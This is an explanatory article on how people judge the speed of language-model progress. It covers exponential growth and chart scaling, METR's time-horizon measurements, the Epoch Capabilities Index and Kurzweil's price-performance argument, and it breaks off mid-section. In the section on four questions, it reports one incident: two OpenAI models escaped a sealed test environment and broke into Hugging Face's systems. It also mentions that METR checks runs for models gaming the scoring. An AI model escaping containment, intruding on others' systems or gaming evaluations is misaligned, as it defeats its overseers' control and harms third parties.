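# How people perceive the pace of progress in language model capability

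## Language models, growth curves and what "pace" means

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. A program that does this well can also answer questions and write essays and computer code. Such programs existed for years before most people had any use for them. Since then, opinion about how fast they improve has swung within months, while their test scores have climbed fairly steadily.

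People disagree about when language models became useful. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, already reported that people had difficulty telling the model's news articles from human ones. The general public began using language models in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), credited 2025 with the first "agents that can do real cognitive work". Programmers name a specific month but don't agree on which one. The software developer Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, picks November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, picks December, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2026).

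Karpathy's case is instructive because he publicly criticized agents shortly before coming to rely on them. In October 2025 he said agents "just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but by December he left about 80% of it to agents.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

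A language model contains numbers called parameters, which determine what it predicts. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. The parameters start out more or less random. In training, developers have the model predict the next piece of a text, compare the prediction with what the human author wrote, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. "Compute" means the arithmetic this takes and, loosely, the chips that do it. Developers pay for compute during training and again whenever somebody uses the model.

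A model trained only in this way continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. With GPT-3, a user described a task in plain words, perhaps added a few worked examples, and the model continued the pattern with no change to its parameters. This was new in 2020, but it was an awkward way to get anything done, and the GPT-3 paper listed tests on which the model still struggled.

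A chatbot is a language model trained further on conversations so that it replies to its user. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it replies, so it uses more compute on each question. An agent works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. According to *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026), for example, a chatbot can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and book one once the passenger approves.

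The same model can serve as all three, which matters for anyone trying to date progress. When Fowler explains why November 2025 was special, he names Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, the software that lets the model work on a programmer's files. Some of what programmers noticed that winter may have come from this software rather than the model. The Christmas break may also have contributed, since Fowler adds that it gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models.

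### A short chronology

- **June 2017.** Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the network design on which later language models rest. They built it for machine translation, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German results by over 2 points on BLEU, a score of how closely a translation matches human ones.
- **May 2020.** OpenAI described GPT-3.
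- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT, after seven years of work on language models, as HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) notes. The "free research preview" drew a million users in five days and 100 million a month by January 2023, according to the Hindi-language report NDTV's *ChatGPT के 4 साल पूरे* (2026).
- **2024.** Models that handle images and sound as well as text became common, and reasoning models appeared.
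- **2025.** Coding agents came into use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November.
- **2026.** Agents spread from programming to phones and office software. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced the start of an "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for a machine that matches people across most mental work). Between 9 and 18 November Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models, by the count in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). ChatGPT turned four with more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to El Observador's *ChatGPT cumple cuatro años* (2026).

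### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal period. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time is constant.

Suppose a weed on a pond doubles its area every day and fills the pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29 and a quarter on day 28. On any day *n*, it covers 2^(*n*−30) of the pond. The table compares it with a weed that also fills the pond on day 30 but adds the same area each day.

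| Day | Weed that doubles daily | Weed that adds 1/30 of the pond daily |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 67% |
| 25 | 3% | 83% |
| 28 | 25% | 93% |
| 29 | 50% | 97% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

Now imagine that the owner looks at the doubling weed on day 25. It covers 1/32 of the pond, and since yesterday it has gained 1/64. If he expects it to go on gaining 1/64 a day, he will conclude that he has 62 days left. He has five. (Psychologists call the general tendency behind this mistake exponential growth bias.)

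The pond is an old French children's riddle, which the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* retold to make a point about natural resources. Its chapter *The Limits to Exponential Growth* does the same calculation for chromium. The known reserves would have lasted about 420 years at a constant rate of use, but 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year.

As the chromium case suggests, exponential growth need not be fast. In everyday speech "exponential" has come to mean "very quick", but in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% a year, which grows exponentially yet takes about 70 years to double. A curve can also get steeper without being exponential. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* tests the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36. The gaps between them widen, but the factor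 from each to the next falls from 4 to 2.25, then 1.78, then 1.56, then 1.44. In exponential growth that factor stays constant, so steps that keep getting bigger are only weak evidence of it.

### Why an exponential curve has no bend of its own

On a chart with a linear scale, an exponential curve looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. People call the bend the "knee" and tend to place it near the present day.

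The knee of an exponential curve, the point where it bends most sharply, depends on how the chart is scaled. On a square chart of the pond's thirty days, with the full pond at the top, the knee is at about day 25. If the last ten days are removed and the rest is stretched to fill the same square, the line looks much the same, but the knee is now at about day 16, even though the weed's growth is unchanged. This happens because shifting an exponential in time multiplies every value by a fixed number, which a change of vertical scale can cancel exactly. Doubling the chart's height without changing its width therefore moves the knee earlier by one doubling time.

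The blog post *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* takes an invented quantity that grows by half each year from 1900 to 2100 and divides the series into twenty-year windows. In every window, little seems to happen for the first ten years and then growth seems to take off, because the value at the midpoint is under 2% of the value at the end. The shape of the curve appears different when the window's length changes. A two-year window looks close to a straight line, and the window from 2020 to 2100 looks flat until the 2090s.

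A standard remedy is to use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal factors (1, 10, 100, 1,000). An exponential curve then "unbends" into a straight line, in the words of MathBench's *What does exponential growth look like?*.

In the 1940s, writers on the treatment of experimental data complained that the position of a curve's knee depends on the scale of the chart. The same argument returned in the mid-2000s in a dispute over the "singularity", a supposed future time when technological change becomes too rapid for anyone to grasp what it will bring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The investor Steve Jurvetson, quoted in the blog post *Singularity is near* (2005), remarked that anyone who redraws a growth chart five years later will find that the knee has moved forward by five years. In *The Singularity Is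 Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was upon him.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" but argued that its later stages can have much larger effects. His example was the internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million and then to 80 million, and this time it changed the world, though the curve had the same shape. Kurzweil also correctly objected that part of Kelly's case extends a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, which is not valid. Kelly's point about ordinary charts does not depend on that extrapolation.

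Both men can be right. A steady exponential has no special moment, but the world it grows into may have several, just as the pond has an edge. The shape of the curve cannot show when those moments occur. Altman made Jurvetson's point in 2025, when he wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Thirteen months later he placed himself at a special moment anyway. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". He may have had good grounds for saying so, but the steepness of recent progress cannot be one of them, because on a smooth exponential the recent past looks steep on every date.

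All of this assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate itself rises, the line on a logarithmic chart gets steeper, and that bend reflects a real change in growth. Growth can also level off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that natural processes that look exponential always turn out to be S-curves. On his reading, Kurzweil's knee is roughly where an S-curve starts to fall below the exponential, with only about tenfold growth remaining. "Always" may be too strong, but an S-curve does have a turning point of its own, and its early part is very hard to tell from an exponential. Measurements are needed to determine whether language models have followed a steady exponential.

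### Four questions inside "how fast is AI moving?"

Suppose a pond owner says on day 25 that not much is happening. That is true of his boat, which can still cross the pond, but not of the weed, which is growing. Arguments over the pace of AI often involve the same confusion, because the question of pace combines at least four separate questions.

Researchers measure how much capability has risen with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score models, and with measures built from benchmarks. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

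How much has usefulness risen? This depends on the job as well as the model. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, compared 19 kinds of business department. It asked whether departments whose tasks the newer model GPT-5.6 handled much better than GPT-5.5 also shifted more of their requests to OpenAI's strongest models. They did, loosely: the correlation was 0.34, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That accounts for about an eighth of the variation between departments, and with only 19 of them a figure of that size could be luck. (Usage is an imperfect stand-in for usefulness, too.)

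Even a single release can give conflicting impressions of progress. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that November's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted. Most of the reactions he gathered were negative, though they were not a random sample. Someone going by those reactions would have called the month a disappointment, while someone going by the model's performance on hard problems would not.

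Whether a rise in capability beat expectations depends on what the observer expected, and expectations change. Altman observes that people are amazed that a program can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. Two observers can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the year was slow, because one had forecast more progress than the other.

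Whether progress is too fast is a judgement about what is good for people, and capability is only one factor in it. Altman called the prospect "incredible, hugely positive" in that July interview. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone could agree with Altman about the speed of progress and want it slowed down, or think progress is much slower than he says and still find it too fast for the safeguards in place.

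The dates people give for the arrival of useful AI mostly mark when it became useful for a particular kind of work. In November 2022, people with no technical training became able to type a question and get a usable reply. In December 2025, one very skilled programmer found it worthwhile to have AI write most of his code. Measurements are needed to tell whether capability also jumped at either date.

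## What the measurements show, and whether growth is exponential

Neither of the dates that people give for the arrival of useful AI stands out in the measurements. The research group Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In December 2025, when Karpathy found that coding agents had begun to work, the strongest new model was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The straight line that Epoch AI draws through the leading models since September 2024 was at 155.0 at that point.

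Whether growth has been exponential is harder to settle, because the answer changes with the measure.

### How METR derives a time horizon

Most talk of an AI exponential goes back to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, or time horizon for short, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The 50% refers to the success rate the measure uses.

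METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on its tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires them, gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates. METR then gives the model its tools and has it attempt every task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task.

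Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Tasks had to be almost eleven times longer for the model's success rate to drop from 80% to 50%.

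The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first measurement. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

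### The series from GPT-4 onwards

The table shows each model's METR horizon and ECI score. The first five horizons come from METR (2026), which re-measured the models in January on a larger set of tasks. The sixth comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
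| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 150 (fixed) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 150.0 (148.0 to 152.7) |
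| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (5 to 66 h) | 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6) |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January figures are slightly out of date. The uncertainty intervals matter much more than that correction, and they are very wide for the newest models. METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the model fails at a good number of tasks, and these models don't fail at many. The January set has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

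In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Longer estimates are therefore extrapolations. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available, but he derived that figure from Anthropic's own capability index, not from timed tasks.

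How fast has the horizon doubled? METR gives several answers:

- 196 days, or roughly seven months, over the whole period since 2019
- 131 days since 2023 (165 days on the older set of tasks)
- 89 days since 2024 (109 days on the older set)

With these seemingly small differences, a one-hour horizon would grow over two years to about 13 hours at the first rate, 48 hours at the second and 300 hours at the third. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Raising the estimates for recent models and lowering those for older ones makes the trend line steeper.

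### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Software tasks are a small part of what language models do. The ECI, which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks, is broader. A model gets credit for doing well on hard benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Progress on this scale has been roughly linear, at two different rates. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI divided the data by date and found that the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's horizons in October 2024.

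Both analyses show the pace roughly doubling, but they date the change differently. The estimate of the slower, earlier pace is less certain than the estimate of the faster one. GPT-4's interval alone spans more than nine points, over a year of progress at the old rate, and Epoch AI advises caution with anything from before 2023.

The index and the horizon can also give different results for a single model. Fowler names Claude Opus 4.5 when he explains why November 2025 was special. Its horizon was about 50% longer than that of GPT-5, released three months earlier (with heavily overlapping intervals), but the two models had the same ECI score. A broad index could easily fail to reflect an improvement that mattered a great deal to programmers.

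### Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026 after METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

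Perhaps less than half of this applies to the field as a whole. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of Anthropic's gain may come from catching up with its rivals. The case for acceleration also relies on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

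Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It also points out that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier years may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

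In the same investigation, people's impressions differed widely from the measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people gave their answers little thought, and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

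### Why the shape depends on the measure

So horizons multiply while the ECI adds. This looks like a contradiction, but it mostly comes from the choice of units. To build the index, Epoch AI treats a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

METR's formula becomes this one if *C* is the logarithm of the horizon and *D* is the logarithm of the task's length. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Epoch AI uses this logarithm when it compares the two measures.

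In the table, each doubling of the 50% horizon since GPT-4 has come with a gain of just under four ECI points. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the figure at about five for the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, those rates imply a doubling every three to four months, consistent with METR's faster estimates. The linear rise in ECI and the exponential growth in time horizons are largely the same progress measured in different units.

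Neither task length nor ECI score is the natural unit of capability. There is little reason to think an eight-hour task is exactly twice as hard as a four-hour task, and even less reason to think a gain of ten ECI points means the same thing at 120 as at 150.

Scores on a single benchmark take a third shape because they can't go above 100%. If a model scores 1% and its odds of solving a problem grow tenfold every year, it will score about 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% over the next four years. The yearly gains are 8, 41, 41 and 8 points. Someone who watched only the score would see a slow start, a breakthrough and then a plateau, though the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

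Two well-known benchmarks went roughly this way. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 competition problems, and the best language model they tried got 6.9% of them right. They warned that simply making models larger would be an impractical way to get strong mathematical reasoning if existing trends held. In September 2024 OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1, its first reasoning model. (The warning holds up better than the score suggests, since o1 relied on long intermediate working and not just on size.)

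Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, rose even more abruptly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o had reached only 5%. In December 2024 Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5%. Nobody would have expected that from a linear or exponential extrapolation of the first four years.

Once top scores are near the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure progress. METR's warning about 16 hours is about the same problem in its own tests.

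### The charge that doubters misread an exponential

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay on his website called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. The "again" refers to Covid-19. He recalls that in early 2020 the coming pandemic was obvious to anyone who extrapolated the case numbers, but politicians and journalists kept treating it as a remote possibility. He thinks people are making the same mistake with AI. They notice a model making errors and conclude that it will never do the job properly, or they chat with two successive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped.

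His main exhibit was METR's chart. According to the description of a podcast he recorded that October, *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, he expected agents to work autonomously for a full day by 2026 and to reach expert-level breadth by 2027. (METR's central estimate did pass eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, on METR's tasks and at 50% success.)

The argument depends on three premises, which are not equally strong: the trend is real, it will continue, and METR's tasks represent the work that people care about.

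### Is the trend real?

This is the strongest of the three. In its original paper, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, with very different absolute horizons, though much of the data is weaker.

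The most common criticism of the measurements is that they are noisy, and METR's staff say so too. Lee reports that after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, David Rein of METR stressed that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. That seems right, but noise of this size can't explain the long-run growth. If GPT-4 was really at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6 at the bottom, the horizon would still have grown more than fortyfold in under three years. That is a doubling about every 195 days, which is also METR's long-run figure.

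Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were too slow by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would shift but the doubling time would not change. It would change only if the error grew with the length of the task. Human times for most of the longest tasks are estimates, so nobody can rule that out.

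### Will it continue?

METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is. These are good reasons to leave a ceiling off the chart, but they aren't evidence that none exists.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini writes that he wouldn't be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only improved in ordinary ways. He thinks people on both sides should widen their margins of error. On this view, Schrittwieser's extrapolation is one reasonable guess, and his mistake, if he makes one, is to assume that people who guess differently don't understand the data.

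METR's chart leaves out what the runs cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the cost of the longest tasks has risen along with their length. If so, part of the trend comes from higher spending, which developers can't keep multiplying forever. On ARC-AGI, for example, o3 scored 75.7% in a cheaper run and 87.5% in one that used 172 times as much computation.

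METR has since begun measuring cost, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would produce the same amount of improvement. The agent produces more on a smaller budget, and the person produces more on a larger one. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. It gave six models up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. This is one contest, and its participants had already found most of the easy gains, so the result shows that cost can be a limit but not how often it is.

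The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suspects that much of the recent gain comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, and less from larger models. That may well be true, but it could point to continued progress as well as to a slowdown, because better tools can sustain the trend after gains from larger models run out.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this conclusion, and that its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

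### Do the tasks represent work?

The argument is weakest in treating METR's tasks as representative of real work, and METR is among those who say so. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can score, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. Models do worse on its messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

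Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. He argues that reliability has been the main problem with language models, and that a chart requiring success only half the time doesn't address it. On the curve from Opus 4.5's first measurement, the horizon falls from almost five hours at 50% to about 7 minutes at 90% and 2 minutes at 95%, though METR warns that figures at very high reliability depend heavily on method. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter threshold gives shorter horizons but similar growth. That holds for the series as a whole but can fail for a single release. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so users who needed 80% reliability had little reason to be impressed.

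In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. Each moves at its own speed, so benchmark scores can double at a regular rate while offices change slowly.

Until recently, there was little data to test any of this on real work. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own researchers use AI. He finds that, at 80% success, the models handled tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

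A gap that large counts against reading the horizon as the length of job a model can take over, but it doesn't refute exponential growth. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 to 22 months at METR's two faster rates, so performance on real work might be a year or two behind the benchmark. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, performance on real work is both lower than on the benchmark and improving more slowly. But his evidence covers only five months at one company, and researchers may hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

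### What "underestimating the curve" can mean

The ECI rose from 136.6 with o1-mini to 150 with GPT-5 in the eleven months to August 2025. Someone who then expected it to keep rising by the same number of points each month, like the pond owner on day 25, would have predicted a score of 162.4 for the following June. The best model that June, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5.

She does the same with time horizons. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 the horizon rose from 1 hour to 3 hours 34 minutes, so she adds the same increase again and expects about 6½ hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours. If she had multiplied by the same factor again, she would have guessed about 14½ hours, which is closer, but her straight-line guess still falls inside METR's interval.

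She reasoned the same way about the same technology both times, but she was almost exactly right on one measure and probably too low by half on the other. Whether she "fails to understand the exponential" therefore depends on which chart she saw.

Schrittwieser's complaint is fair against people who expected no progress, because every measure here rose, and against anyone who assumes linear growth in the length of software tasks models can complete, when that growth is exponential. It is much weaker against a manager who expects next year's models to help her staff only a little more than this year's, because no one has yet shown that usefulness in a particular office grows exponentially. On Naam's figures, the people who misjudged models' usefulness for real work in 2026 were the ones who inferred it directly from the benchmark curve, and they overestimated it.

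## Kurzweil's explanation of why language models worked only recently

For more than forty years, Ray Kurzweil has charted price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys after inflation. He uses the chart to explain why language models existed for years before they were very useful. He argues that the computation they needed cost too much until about 2022.

Kurzweil's explanation accounts well for why nobody had ChatGPT in 1990. But the price-performance of computing grows only about two and a half times in two years, so the explanation accounts poorly for why people had ChatGPT in 2022 and not in 2020.

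### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) bases the wider theory behind the chart on two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers lead to faster improvement. In the second, people spend more on improving computing as it becomes better value.

He also gives the theory as a small mathematical model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Together these give

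d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *W*

*W* and *V* both grow exponentially because each grows in proportion to its own size. Kurzweil then assumes that spending, *N*, also grows exponentially. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *N* × *W*, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He calls this "double" exponential growth.

The model assumes that adding knowledge never gets harder. If *W* instead grew at a rate proportional to the square root of *V*, it would increase only as the square of time, not exponentially. Kurzweil considers his version conservative, because innovations multiply each other's effects. Determining whether they multiply fast enough requires evidence from the history of computing.

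As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote the essay. Growth has since stayed exponential, but its rate has stopped rising. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and estimates that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computation as in 2005. Doubling every year would have given about 260,000 times as much by 2023.

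### The linear view and the exponential view

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters miss this growth because they hold what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, in which progress continues at its current pace. On the "historical exponential" view, the pace keeps multiplying. He thinks the linear view comes naturally because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and because people's impressions of the pace come mostly from the recent past. (Psychologists have found a similar habit in laboratory experiments.)

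His best example is the human genome. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could transcribe the whole genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace, the job would take 10,000 years. But if output doubles every year, the share completed after *n* years is (2^*n* − 1)/10,000, which reaches the whole genome in the fourteenth year. After seven years, about half the total time, only 1.3% would be complete. The real project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

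The doubters allowed for some improvement but still expected the work to take a century or more, so they were not purely linear thinkers. They underestimated the growth rate, which is an easier mistake to make than ignoring growth altogether.

The genome also has a fixed number of letters to count, but technology in general has no equivalent. Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, assuming that the pace doubles every decade. (He seems to count each decade at the pace reached by its end. Continuous doubling gives about 14,800 years.) The figure can't be checked, because nobody knows what a "year of progress" contains.

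Kurzweil also warns against overestimating the pace of progress. During the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000, investors priced shares as if the internet would grow far faster than its actual exponential rate. Kurzweil made a similar mistake himself at a conference in 2003. James Watson, the codiscoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs were five to ten years away, since researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking a gene. No such drug reached the market within ten years.

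### What he says about language models

Kurzweil has applied the chart to language models mainly in talks and interviews:

- September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that models of about 10 billion parameters (he called them bytes) "didn't work very well", while models of 100 billion worked fairly well.
- Early 2024, at an event for AI companies. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he told the venture capital firm's audience that there had been no large language models "even three years ago".
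- March 2024, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. According to the machine-made transcript in Coconote's *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*, he said the models had "only been feasible for two years" and that earlier ones worked badly.
- April 2024, at the TED conference. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, said they "didn't work very well three years ago, began to work two years ago".
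- 2025, in an interview that the podcast repeated on New Year's Eve. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he said that language models began about four years earlier and at first "didn't actually work very well".

In these remarks, Kurzweil dates the change to 2021 or 2022. The TED version points to the spring of 2022, around the date Epoch AI gives for GPT-3.5, so he is dating the model rather than ChatGPT, which most people first encountered that November.

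Language models came a couple of years sooner than Kurzweil expected. He said at South by Southwest that he had finished his new book a year earlier without really covering them, then delayed it to add them. At the Bessemer event he said that in 1999 he had predicted "things like large language models now". Both statements can be true, because his forecast was for human-level AI by 2029, and some kind of capable language program had to come first. But he did not use his chart to predict that language models would arrive in 2022.

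### The argument in steps

Put together, his remarks make an argument like this:

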